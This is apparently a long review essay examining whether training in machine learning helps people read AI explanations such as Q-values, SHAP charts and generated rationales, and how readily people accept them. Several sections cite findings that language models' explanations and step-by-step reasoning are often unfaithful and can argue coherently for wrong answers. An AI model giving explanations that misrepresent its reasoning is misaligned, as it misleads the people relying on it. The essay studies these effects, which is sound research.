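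Ehsan and colleagues interpret both lines of reasoning as heuristics, which dual-process theory associates with fast, automatic thinking. The students probably learned their shortcut from computing courses, where numbers usually have a method behind them and often help to find errors. The shortcut fails when the numbers appear without the labels that made them useful. The researchers suggest that the same habit could help explain why data scientists trust SHAP's output too much.

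This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how quickly or carefully participants thought. They wrote their reasons after choosing a ranking, so some of the reasons may be justifications they thought of afterwards. The paper also describes how common each view was with words such as "many" and "some" instead of counts, so it gives good evidence that both lines of reasoning exist but can't show what share of either group followed them.

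### Did AI training cause the difference?

Students and workers did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numerical robot's intelligence, although the paper uses the intelligence rankings as its main illustration that students were more inclined to overtrust numbers. The students' odds of ranking the robot higher were an estimated 1.5 times the workers', but the published standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 2.9, which is compatible with both no difference and a large one.

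The groups did differ in how they ranked the numerical robot's intelligence relative to the action robot's. According to the paper's appendix, the odds of a higher intelligence ranking for the numerical robot were 2.48 times those for the action robot among students, and 0.82 times among workers. The first ratio is 3.03 times the second (p = 0.014). This gap is the product of two differences. The students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were 1.55 times the workers', and the workers' odds of ranking the action robot higher were 1.96 times the students'. The students' lower ranking of the action robot therefore contributed more to the gap than their higher ranking of the numerical robot.

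Rankings make these two explanations hard to separate, because moving one robot down moves another up. A student who found the action robot's announcements empty might put it last and the numerical robot second without being impressed by the numbers. The ban on ties made this worse, because the robots behaved identically and students couldn't give the most defensible answer, that they were equally intelligent. Rating each robot separately, say from 1 to 10, would have shown whether students thought highly of the numerical robot or just thought less of the action robot.

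A common correction for testing five questions at once requires a p-value below 0.01. Of the other differences, those in understandability and second chances meet this threshold, but the difference in confidence doesn't. The overall ratio of 2.15 appears to come from a regression that treats each person's five rankings of a robot as independent. If so, its p-value is too small, because someone who likes the numerical robot for one reason will often rank it well on other questions too.

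Even the clear differences may not be due to AI training. The workers also had to have no programming knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI course from that of general familiarity with code. Students who choose a computing degree may already have been more comfortable with numbers. The groups had similar ages and levels of education, but university students probably differ in other ways from people who do paid tasks online. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign people to the groups at random, and that familiarity with technology or previous use of AI could account for some of the results. A study that tested the same students before and after the course would be more informative, especially if it also followed students who could program but weren't taking the course.

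The researchers also point out that they studied one kind of AI agent, one controlled task and three kinds of explanation. The students came from a single course, although more than 1,500 schools use its textbook.

The experiment provides even less evidence about reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject an output. VentureBeat's headline, *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), called undergraduates experts and described rankings as reliance. Yet *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which people's sense that a system was explainable correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

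No direct replication seems to have been published. The closest later test is the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), a game-like experiment in which experts tended to value detailed technical information and indicators of the model's reliability, while novices responded better to narratives and examples. This fits the students' greater interest in numbers. But a reliability indicator is a number with a stated meaning, so valuing it isn't a mistake. The experiment didn't test whether experts also value numbers they can't interpret, and it had a moderate sample and relied on self-reported trust. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did record decisions, but its most striking result concerns written explanations.

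A replication today might also give different results. Ehsan and colleagues collected their data before July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when fluent text from a machine was new to most people. Chatbots have since made it common, which could change how people see the rationale robot and therefore where they rank the other two.

### How a company's staff read accuracy scores

People who use numbers at work have more reason to question them than people who watch videos of robots. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, including more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, business analysts and executives. Passi, who later co-wrote the robot study, worked there as a data scientist in 2017.

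One project aimed to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. The team had two models, with accuracy scores of about 20 and 30 per cent. A business analyst who had expected 80 or 90 per cent took these scores as a sign of failure. The data science team was also disappointed at first, but gradually stopped treating the score as important. Its members argued that customers leave for reasons no dataset records, and that a few correct warnings were better than none. Their project manager wanted people to look at the four possible results behind a score: customers predicted to leave who leave, those predicted to leave who stay, those predicted to stay who stay, and those predicted to stay who leave.

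He also complained that when the team reported 90 per cent accuracy, business staff took this to mean the team was 90 per cent sure that the customers it named would leave. Their reading was close to correct, because accuracy in this project meant the share of customers flagged as likely to leave who actually left, as Passi and Jackson explain in a footnote. If 90 of 100 flagged customers leave, a flagged customer chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of leaving. His complaint would be justified under the usual definition of accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. If 5 per cent of customers leave, a model that predicts that everyone will stay is 95 per cent accurate but identifies nobody who will leave.

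Whether 30 per cent was a good score depends on the percentage of all customers who leave. If 5 per cent leave, a list on which 30 per cent leave is six times as good as a random list, but if 25 per cent leave, it is only 1.2 times as good. Without the overall rate, the analyst's disappointment and the team's later optimism were both hard to justify.

Passi and Jackson's fieldwork also complicates the idea that data scientists read scores more critically. In several cases, people broke a disappointing number down into its parts, but they often accepted a satisfactory one without examining it. Training may have given the data scientists the skill to question any score, but they used it mainly on scores they didn't like. This weakness differs from the students' general respect for numbers, and it could be harder to notice because the data scientists are competent when they do question a score.

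The business staff didn't treat obscure numbers as a sign of intelligence. When the team replaced its yes-or-no predictions with a probability for each customer, the analysts found the probabilities helpful but wanted to know how the model had produced them. They were less demanding about a list of the model's most heavily weighted inputs, and called the results useful within minutes of seeing it because several inputs matched what they already believed about their customers. When one analyst asked why an input he considered important ranked low, the project manager replied that the business might already be giving it so much attention that it no longer predicted who would leave. That may have been true, but it allowed both expected and unexpected results to count as support for the model.

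In a second, less successful project, a data scientist trained a neural network to predict which applicants for car loans had credit scores above 500. It reached 76 per cent accuracy, but only after he deleted the applicants with scores between 476 and 525, who were the hardest to classify. The business team couldn't follow the numbers and formulas in the presentation they were given, and they didn't trust the model enough even for a pilot test. The data scientist himself thought it was unimportant to understand how the model reached its decisions.

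The workers' rankings in the robot experiment fit this reaction better than they fit a general faith in numbers. The workers found the numerical robot hard to understand and had less confidence in it than in the action robot, even if some thought it intelligent. The business team had to decide whether to act on a model's output, and apparent intelligence may count for less when money is at stake.

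The fieldwork covers one company and a data science team of eight to eleven people, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Job titles are a poor guide to training here. One of the business analysts on the loan project had a graduate degree in applied statistics, while one of the data scientists on the subscription project had an engineering degree and several online certificates. The data scientists had also built the models and had a reason to defend them, so part of the difference between the two groups may reflect their interests rather than their knowledge.

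### Explainability pitfalls

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses the robot experiment to introduce the broader concept of an explainability pitfall, a harmful effect of an AI explanation that nobody intended or anticipated. A pitfall may lead people to misplace their trust, overestimate or underestimate what a system can do, or act against their own interests. A dark pattern, by contrast, is a design that deliberately tricks users. Ehsan and Riedl displayed the Q-values in good faith and didn't expect unlabelled numbers to make a robot seem more intelligent. A dishonest developer who knew about this effect could turn the pitfall into a dark pattern by displaying made-up numbers.

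The concept is useful because it separates harm from motive. A bank that publishes its model's real internal values may mislead customers as badly as one that invents them, so the designers' honesty isn't enough to make an explanation safe. The robot experiment is only a partial example, since it recorded misplaced impressions but no harmful decisions. Ehsan and Riedl accept that a pitfall doesn't always lead to harm. In their short account of the experiment, they also stress that students judged the least understandable robot to be more intelligent, but don't mention that the same students ranked the rationale robot even higher.

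*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that overly complex explanations can also have the opposite effect, causing misplaced distrust and leading people to question good outputs. The workers had low confidence in the numerical robot, so if they had to choose a robot to fetch their food, they might under-rely on a sound one, rejecting it because it displayed Q-values.

The proposed remedies are mostly meant to make people think before they accept an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues suggest combining numbers with words, adding prompts or delays, and showing examples in which the numbers are wrong or meaningless. They also recommend "seamful" design, which reveals how the conditions a system was built for differ from those in which people use it. For example, a loan officer in South Asia might learn that the bank's model was trained on North American data. The officer could then reconsider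 the rejection of a wealthy farmer whose kind of income is rare in that data. Both papers also propose changes to how people learn about AI.

Neither paper tested any of these remedies. A warning that Q-values explain very little could make students more skeptical of Q-values in general, so that they also ignore one that correctly shows the robot is about to enter the lava.

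## Do people trained in machine learning read feature attributions correctly?

The numbers in the robot experiment had no labels, so even students who had studied the method could do little with them. Feature attributions are a fairer test of training because they come with axis titles and documentation, and data scientists are among their main intended users. Experience with machine learning seems to help people read values off these charts. But most practitioners in the largest survey couldn't explain what the values meant, and many accepted charts that should have made them suspicious. People without training also do poorly, but researchers have given them different tests, so it's hard to say how much training helps.

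### Data scientists and faulty data

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports an early study of how data scientists use attribution charts. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, then built these problems into a realistic task and watched 11 people with machine-learning experience attempt it. Finally, they ran a survey with 197 usable responses.

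The task used American census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of the 11 participants had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input. A GAM's charts show these contributions directly, whereas SHAP calculates its scores afterwards for a model too complex to display. Everyone received a short tutorial and answered ten questions, six of them about the problems below.

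| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The age of 10 per cent of the high earners was replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours were grouped into wide bands, such as 30–60 | 3 |
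| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model, based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Because the researchers changed the ages of high earners only, the model learned that 38-year-olds earn more, and its chart had a spike at that age. The chart described the model accurately, so a careful reader could have used the spike to find the fault in the data. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that its result agreed with SHAP about age and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same altered data, so it couldn't have exposed the fault.

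On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems. They did best on outdated data and on the small number of cases, which people could largely recognize from general knowledge of machine learning. On the other four problems, the 11 participants noticed something in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

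Some of this confidence came from the tools' reputation. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of their tools, one of them after realizing that they didn't understand how SHAP calculated its scores.

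Eleven people are too few to give reliable percentages, and Kaur and colleagues did not include an untrained group. Their observations show that a background in machine learning isn't enough to prevent these mistakes, but not whether it makes them less likely.

### What practitioners think the scores mean

The survey used the same data and models. To take part, people had to rate their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They answered four multiple-choice questions about the charts, such as which input was the third most important, and described in their own words what each axis showed.

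Few people could explain the score axis. For the chart that explained a prediction about one person, 5.6 per cent described the axis accurately, 16.4 per cent were partly right, 23.4 per cent just repeated its title, such as "Shap value", and 54.6 per cent showed no understanding of it. For the chart of each input's overall importance, only 1.9 per cent described it accurately. People who misunderstood the scores often took them for the model's predictions or for the correct answers in the data. In the loan example, this would be like reading income's +0.23 as a 23 per cent chance of repayment.

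Writing a description takes effort, so someone near the end of a 44-minute survey may copy an axis title despite knowing more. The many descriptions that were wrong are harder to explain this way.

Kaur and colleagues also showed 97 of the participants charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least influential inputs appeared the most important. These participants were about as confident as those who saw the real charts that the explanations were reasonable. They had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they noticed something odd. But they weren't detectably more likely to mention a suspicion, or to judge the model unready for use. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

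Within this group, people who had used machine learning for longer, and those whose jobs involved it more, answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Together with the other background measures, these two explained about 27 per cent of the variation in scores. People with more experience also considered the model less ready for deployment.

That caution was appropriate, because the data were faulty. But every participant saw a model trained on the faulty data, so we can't tell from the survey whether experience made people better at recognizing a bad model or just more skeptical of any model. The paper describes the correlations between experience and confidence as strong, but they were weak by most standards (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model). The researchers also hadn't planned these analyses in advance.

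### Do ready-made charts help practitioners?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether the charts changed practitioners' conclusions. Their 119 participants rated their machine-learning experience at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7 and had practised for just over three years on average. One group of 25 worked in an ordinary programming notebook without ready-made explanations. The other four groups had SHAP charts, GAM charts or one of two interactive tools built on these methods. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the census data, again with planted faults.

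In one question, participants saw the attribution for a single person, but not the prediction, and had to work out what the model had predicted. Adding up the bars gave the correct answer, more than $50,000. One tempting wrong answer relied on a large negative bar, which was only the model's starting value before it took any inputs into account. Another relied on the fact that the person had never married, which fits a common assumption about who earns well.

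People with the ordinary notebook answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 42.4 per cent for those with SHAP charts and 44.2 per cent for those with GAM charts. People with the interactive tools did no better, at 40.9 and 41.7 per cent. The notebook group spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the others spent between three and five. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, the habit of stopping at an answer that seems good enough. People can get such an answer quickly from a chart, whereas those who have to write code or read documentation stay engaged for longer.

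Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40 per cent. Participants with charts scored at most slightly higher. Those with SHAP charts also chose each type of answer about as often as they would have by guessing. Satisficing could explain this, but so could clicking through the questions with little effort. The researchers recruited partly through social media and relied on self-rated experience, so some participants may have had less training than they claimed.

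The notebook group could get information similar to the attributions from hints and by running code, and they opened about twice as many hints as the people with SHAP charts. The experiment therefore didn't compare people who had this information with people who didn't. It is better evidence that practitioners read ready-made charts too quickly than that attributions are harmful.

Neither familiarity with machine learning nor experience with explanation tools predicted whether people settled for plausible answers in general. People who had spent more hours with these tools were somewhat less likely to choose wrong answers based on the most conspicuous part of a chart, but measures of experience explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in these errors.

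The two studies also found opposite relationships between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). In the later experiment, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (−0.25). Differences between the questions may explain part of this. Someone who finds the third-longest bar on a chart usually knows it, but it is harder to tell whether a conclusion drawn from the bar is sound. The notebook group, which was less confident and more accurate, probably accounts for some of the negative correlation too.

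### Untrained readers and the illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain a device or answer questions about it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading Shapley values. They ran one study with 40 participants, supervised by video call, and a second online with 107. Of the 147 participants, 97 said they lacked practical knowledge of AI and 33 said they had some.

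Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red shading marked facts about an applicant that raised the prediction above the 32 per cent average, and blue shading marked facts that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load more requests or enter an imaginary applicant to see what the model would predict.

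After exploring the table, participants wrote an explanation of how the model worked and took an eight-question test. In six questions, they predicted the model's output for an applicant by choosing one of five ranges. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| When participants rated their understanding | Online group, average | Supervised group, average |
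|---|---|---|
| Before seeing attributions | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the attributions | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The attributions made the online group feel that they understood the model better. They then answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Afterwards, they were less confident in their understanding than before they saw any attributions. The supervised group spent more than twice as long exploring the table but averaged only 2.85 correct answers.

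The supervised group gives clearer evidence of an illusion, because their ratings fell as soon as they tried to put their understanding into words. The online group's ratings barely moved until they saw their results, so the fall may partly reflect disappointment at a low mark. Nobody took the test before seeing the attributions, so the participants' small advantage over guessing could have come from the attributions or just from seeing the predictions for many applicants.

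Chromik and colleagues suggest two reasons for the illusion. People who can name a model's inputs may think they know how it combines them, and people may draw general rules from a few examples that don't hold for other cases. The first reason may also apply to data scientists, many of whom could identify the most important input on a chart but couldn't say what its score measured.

### Which misreadings do both groups make?

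The clearest mistake that trained and untrained people share is treating a sensible-looking attribution as evidence that the model is right. In the 2020 survey, some practitioners cited the charts as a reason to deploy the model, and one with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in a chart with rearranged names. The business analysts in Passi and Jackson's fieldwork similarly called a model's results useful because the results matched existing beliefs. Such a match makes the model's behaviour look reasonable but doesn't show that its predictions are accurate.

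Practitioners also read attributions as causes. One survey participant approved of the model because it "correctly" associated widowhood with higher earnings, and explained that widowed people are more likely to inherit assets, though the chart contained no information about inheritance. Another participant, who saw a chart with rearranged names, came up with an explanation in which education, full-time work, marriage and race all indicated a high income, and thought it made sense. If people can explain a scrambled chart as easily as a real one, being able to explain a chart is no evidence of understanding it. The test by Chromik and colleagues couldn't measure how common this mistake is among untrained people, since someone can predict a model's output correctly while being wrong about what causes loan defaults.

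Untrained readers more obviously made the mistake of treating the attribution for one case as a rule for others. An input's score depends on the other inputs, so the same value can score higher in one case than in another. The loan applicant whose income scored +0.23 had a debt that lowered the estimate. Suppose a second applicant has the same income but a smaller debt, and the model gives 0.60 with only the debt and 0.72 with both inputs. The income now scores +0.16. A reader who assumed from the first chart that this income always adds 0.23 would overestimate its effect for the second applicant. These differences are much harder to track with seven inputs, as in the loan study.

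Data scientists may be more cautious here. Eight of the 11 whom Kaur and colleagues observed recognized that they couldn't work out how to improve a model from the attributions for 20 misclassified people. This is one of the few cases where training seems to have helped people make an inference rather than read a value. However, their task was difficult enough to invite doubt, while participants in the loan study were asked to make predictions and had no option to say that they couldn't.

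### Numerical skill and training

Training may matter partly because trained people are better with numbers. Gleaves and colleagues examined this with the same 38 people whose sense of discovery they had measured. The participants used systems that built machine-learning models automatically, then rated how well they could make sense of the results. They also took tests of numerical ability and a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

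Scores on these tests tended to rise together, so the researchers combined them into a single measure. People who scored one unit higher on it rated their ability to make sense of the output 0.53 units higher, with a standard error of 0.23. The researchers' procedure for choosing predictors left out self-rated expertise in data science because it didn't improve the prediction enough.

These results don't justify concluding that numerical skill matters but training doesn't. Participants who used machine-learning tools in their work also gave higher ratings, by an estimated 0.54 units (standard error 0.29), which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Self-rated expertise was closely associated with how good people thought they were with numbers, so it may have measured confidence more than knowledge. The analysis also selected predictors by how well they fitted the data from these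 38 people, which tends to make the remaining results look stronger than they are.

The outcome was also self-rated. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I can explain what the system's results mean", but nobody checked their explanations. In the loan study, the online group felt they understood the model better after seeing attributions, but then got most of the test wrong. Such ratings therefore can't show that numerate people read the output more accurately.

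### Putting the charts into words

If experts and non-experts both struggle with charts, written explanations might help. Chromik noted in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine-learning experts find Shapley charts hard to interpret, and that earlier research had found benefits from combining visuals with text. Language models can now write this text from an image of the chart.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people recruited online. Each participant saw seven explanations of model behaviour, including SHAP charts, a LIME chart and a heatmap of a circuit board, both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The text described what the model did, how to read the chart and what it showed in that instance. After each explanation, participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with one statement about understanding how the model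 worked and one about trusting its prediction.

The text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. After adjusting for presentation order and differences between the charts, the estimated increases were 0.352 points for understanding and 0.256 points for trust. Only 75 participants passed all three attention checks, but their results were similar.

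Truss and colleagues didn't test AI knowledge, so their experiment can't show whether it changed the effect. They did ask participants how often they used AI and how often they used tools that explain AI. Frequent users of explanation tools gained less in perceived understanding and trust, perhaps because their ratings started higher and had less room to rise. Frequent users of AI in general gained more trust. However, frequency of use is a poor measure of training. About 59 per cent of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample and suggests that some may have counted ordinary chatbots.

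The experiment didn't measure comprehension either. Participants never had to say what a score meant, predict an output or spot a fault, so someone who confidently misread every chart could still give the highest rating for understanding. The text may have taught them something, since for the circuit board it correctly explained that the heatmap showed where, but not why, the model had detected an anomaly. But participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many may have skimmed it.

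The increase in trust is also difficult to judge. According to the text for the circuit board, the heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent in an earlier study. People who became more trusting because of that figure were responding to evidence that the heatmaps are useful, but any who did so because the chart now felt clear may have made the same mistake as the data scientists who took a tidy chart as a reason to deploy the model. The researchers' statistical analysis linked most of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding, but both were self-ratings from the same people, and the design can't show that one caused the other.

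## Does AI experience protect people from persuasive written rationales?

People with AI experience seem harder to persuade with written explanations, but there is little evidence that they are better at spotting incorrect ones. Most studies ask only about "experience" or "familiarity", which could mean a degree in machine learning or a year of using ChatGPT. One study that recorded technical knowledge and use of AI separately had 16 participants.

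### Easy to read, hard to check

To read the loan model's chart, someone has to learn what a score of +0.23 measures and which average it starts from. They can understand a generated rationale such as "debt is high relative to income" without learning either. This may partly explain why both groups in the robot experiment ranked the robot that gave reasons highest.

However, the chart is easier to check. It covers every input, its scores have to add up, and anyone with access to the model can recalculate them. A rationale has no fixed form, so it may mention only two of seven inputs, and the reader can't tell whether the other five had no effect or were left out. Even a true statement in a rationale can be unfaithful, as in the earlier postcode example.

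Research gives readers little reason to assume that a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found language models' explanations are often unfaithful, and others that found people can easily get models to rationalize incorrect information. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) cites Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found that the step-by-step reasoning models write is not always faithful either.

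Kim and colleagues' preparation for an experiment also shows that ChatGPT can write a usable rationale for an answer whether or not the answer is correct. For each of 12 factual questions, they asked it why the correct answer was correct, then separately why the incorrect answer was correct. Every paragraph it wrote was usable with only minor edits, and nine of the 12 that defended a wrong answer contained no contradictions.

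The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so their results don't show how often a model misrepresents its own reasoning. But if a model can write a coherent case for either answer, coherence is weak evidence that the answer is right. The researchers used a model from 2024. Newer models may give fewer wrong answers, but if they also write better, the remaining wrong answers could be harder to notice.

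### Who changes their mind after seeing an explanation?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes an online study in which people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of information such as grades, family background and tuition debt. They recorded their own prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. They got no feedback, and the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

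Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the AI's suggestion, 74 also saw the important entries in the table highlighted in red and green, 63 also saw a bar chart, and 74 also read a text. All three explanations gave the same information about how much each input mattered for that prediction, so the text was a feature attribution put into words. The study is a good test of whether prose persuades people more than a chart with the same content, but a chatbot's free-form argument could have a different effect.

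Participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time on their own and 72.3 per cent after seeing the AI's suggestion. They would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its suggestion 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. This difference was statistically significant, so they had some ability to tell when the AI was right.

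Participants also reported whether they had prior experience with AI. The analysis codes this only as yes or no, so it doesn't separate training from use. The table below shows how often each group switched when the AI disagreed with them. The values of d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from the published percentages.

| Explanation | AI experience | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
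|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | Yes | 47.1% | 32.3% | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| All four conditions | No | 51.0% | 40.2% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Text | Yes | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Text | No | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| Bar chart | Yes | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Overall, wrong suggestions misled experienced people 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for others. But experienced people also followed correct suggestions slightly less often. They had a somewhat higher threshold for changing their minds and were perhaps slightly better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. The researchers couldn't tell from their data whether these people interpreted the explanations better or were just more skeptical.

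The text had a large effect on people without AI experience. They switched to agree with the AI about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right, so the text gave them little help in deciding when to agree.

The researchers didn't test most of these differences, including those involving the 32.3 and 40.2 per cent figures, the 73.3 per cent for text and the 59.0 per cent for bar charts. Their main statistical model of switching combined right and wrong suggestions. In that model, reading the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 for inexperienced people and by about 1.8 for experienced people. The ratio between these two effects was 0.28, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.88, so the difference between the groups could be very large or quite small. AI experience by itself had no detectable effect on switching. The model was exploratory, since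 the researchers built it after their original plan failed, and they examined several other interactions.

The best-supported result is therefore that the text changed the minds of inexperienced people more than those of experienced people. This is a difference in how readily people accepted the AI's suggestions. The evidence that experience helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones consists of percentages that were not statistically tested and are based on few decisions. Each person saw four wrong suggestions, which could mislead them only where their own first answer was correct. There were at most 296 such decisions in the text group and 252 in the bar-chart group, each total split between experienced and inexperienced people.

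The study also took place in two rounds. In the first, which included the no-explanation and highlighting groups, the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and then made explanations to fit them. In the second, which included the bar-chart and text groups, they used a real model and SHAP. This change could account for some of the apparent effect of text compared with no explanation, but it doesn't affect the comparison between text and bar charts.

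### Does each group trust a different format?

The text misled inexperienced people most, and the bar chart misled experienced people most. This may suggest that inexperienced people trust words and experienced people trust charts, which would also fit the computing students' greater interest in the numerical robot.

But both the bar chart and the text seem to have persuaded inexperienced people, while experienced people resisted the text. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced people switched 72.6 per cent of the time with the chart and 76.7 per cent with the text. In the statistical model, the chart multiplied their odds of switching by 4.9, though with a very wide interval (1.2 to 20.7), and AI experience didn't detectably change this effect.

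The idea that experienced people are especially swayed by charts rests mainly on the 59.0 per cent figure. They followed the chart more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which would mean the chart did them more harm than good. But there were so few decisions that this could easily be chance. The idea would be more convincing if another study found the same pattern.

If experience does make people resist text more than charts, this may be because people who use chatbots have probably seen fluent text turn out to be wrong, but few of them will have seen a SHAP chart mislead anyone. They could become wary of text without learning anything about machine learning. The data scientists who accepted charts of faulty models show that technical training doesn't necessarily make people wary of charts either. The bar-chart result is therefore compatible with either chatbot use or technical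 training.

People took about four times as long over their final decision with the text as with no explanation, and about three times as long with the bar chart. AI experience made no detectable difference (the estimated ratio between the two groups was 1.02, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.80 to 1.30), so experienced people don't seem to have resisted the text by reading it for longer. But time is a rough measure of attention, and experienced people could have used the same few seconds better.

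Most participants didn't read every explanation closely. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the incorrect option, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. They had little reason to look, because this was the easiest of the 15 cases and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the study, people made their final decision in about half the time when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Readers may therefore scrutinise a bad rationale least when they have already made the same mistake as the model.

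The preferences that Park and colleagues recorded are compatible with this. Two advisors recommended the option that participants' values favoured, but only one of them argued from those values. Participants chose these two almost equally often, 31 and 29 per cent of the time. They still preferred the advisor that argued from their values for the opposite option, choosing it 40 per cent of the time.

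Before the main study, the researchers asked 42 other people to check the replies. These annotators identified the recommended option 98 per cent of the time and usually recognized the value behind it. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, they rated the difference at only 3.02 out of 5 on average. People may notice an argument's conclusion more readily than its reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because annotators comparing similar recommendations side by side may be reacting to wording as well as reasons.

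### Using AI and knowing how it works

Kim and colleagues began with a small study that recorded what people knew about language models separately from how often they used them. In June 2024, they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants counted as having high knowledge if they reported technical knowledge of language models or considered themselves experts, and as heavy users if they used such models at least daily. The researchers moved two participants to a different knowledge group because their survey answers didn't match the experience they described.

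Nine of the 16 participants interpreted ChatGPT's responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some based this on the step-by-step layout of a mathematical answer, and others on the inclusion of sources. One daily user with little technical knowledge thought it was "very clear" how ChatGPT had arrived at its answer.

Others strongly rejected the idea. One argued that developers had trained ChatGPT to give answers that look like explanations because people find them useful. Another thought its explanations described how a normal person would reach the answer. The paper quotes three people with this view. All had high technical knowledge, but one used language models every day, one used them once or twice a month and one never used them. Their objection seems to have come from knowing how the models work, since practice alone can't explain it in someone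 who never used them.

However, technical knowledge did not always protect people. About half of the nine people who saw the responses as somewhat faithful had high knowledge, though this count is approximate because the paper classifies a few participants inconsistently. Kim and colleagues conclude that this belief was especially common among people who knew little about language models, but their sample supports that only weakly and is better evidence that some knowledgeable people share the mistake.

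A correct belief about faithfulness may not change what people accept. In the first part of the study, ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and participants gave the same wrong answer nine of those times. Their average confidence in these answers was 6.15 out of 7, about the same as when they agreed with a correct response. The paper doesn't compare the error rates of participants who believed the explanations and those who didn't, and 13 cases would be too few for a reliable comparison.

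Fan and colleagues studied a larger group of 205 people, who reported how familiar they were with AI and rated their trust in its answers. Less familiar people tended to keep more trust in wrong answers that came with misleading explanations, but this is only a descriptive trend. Comparing people who were not familiar with AI at all to those with expert-level knowledge would be most informative about training, but the researchers considered these groups too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

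This trend alone also isn't evidence about discrimination, and the outcome was a trust rating, not a decision. The study didn't train anyone to resist persuasion, so other differences between participants that are associated with familiarity could explain the trend.

Park and colleagues used a broader measure of AI literacy that mixed use with knowledge. Participants rated their skill at choosing and using AI tools, their alertness to misuse and their familiarity with the limitations of generative AI. They also reported how often they used it. The researchers dropped a negatively worded question that didn't fit with the rest and averaged the other seven. They then divided participants into three bands: 38 people scored below 5 out of 7, 58 scored from 5 to 5.99, and 25 scored 6 or above.

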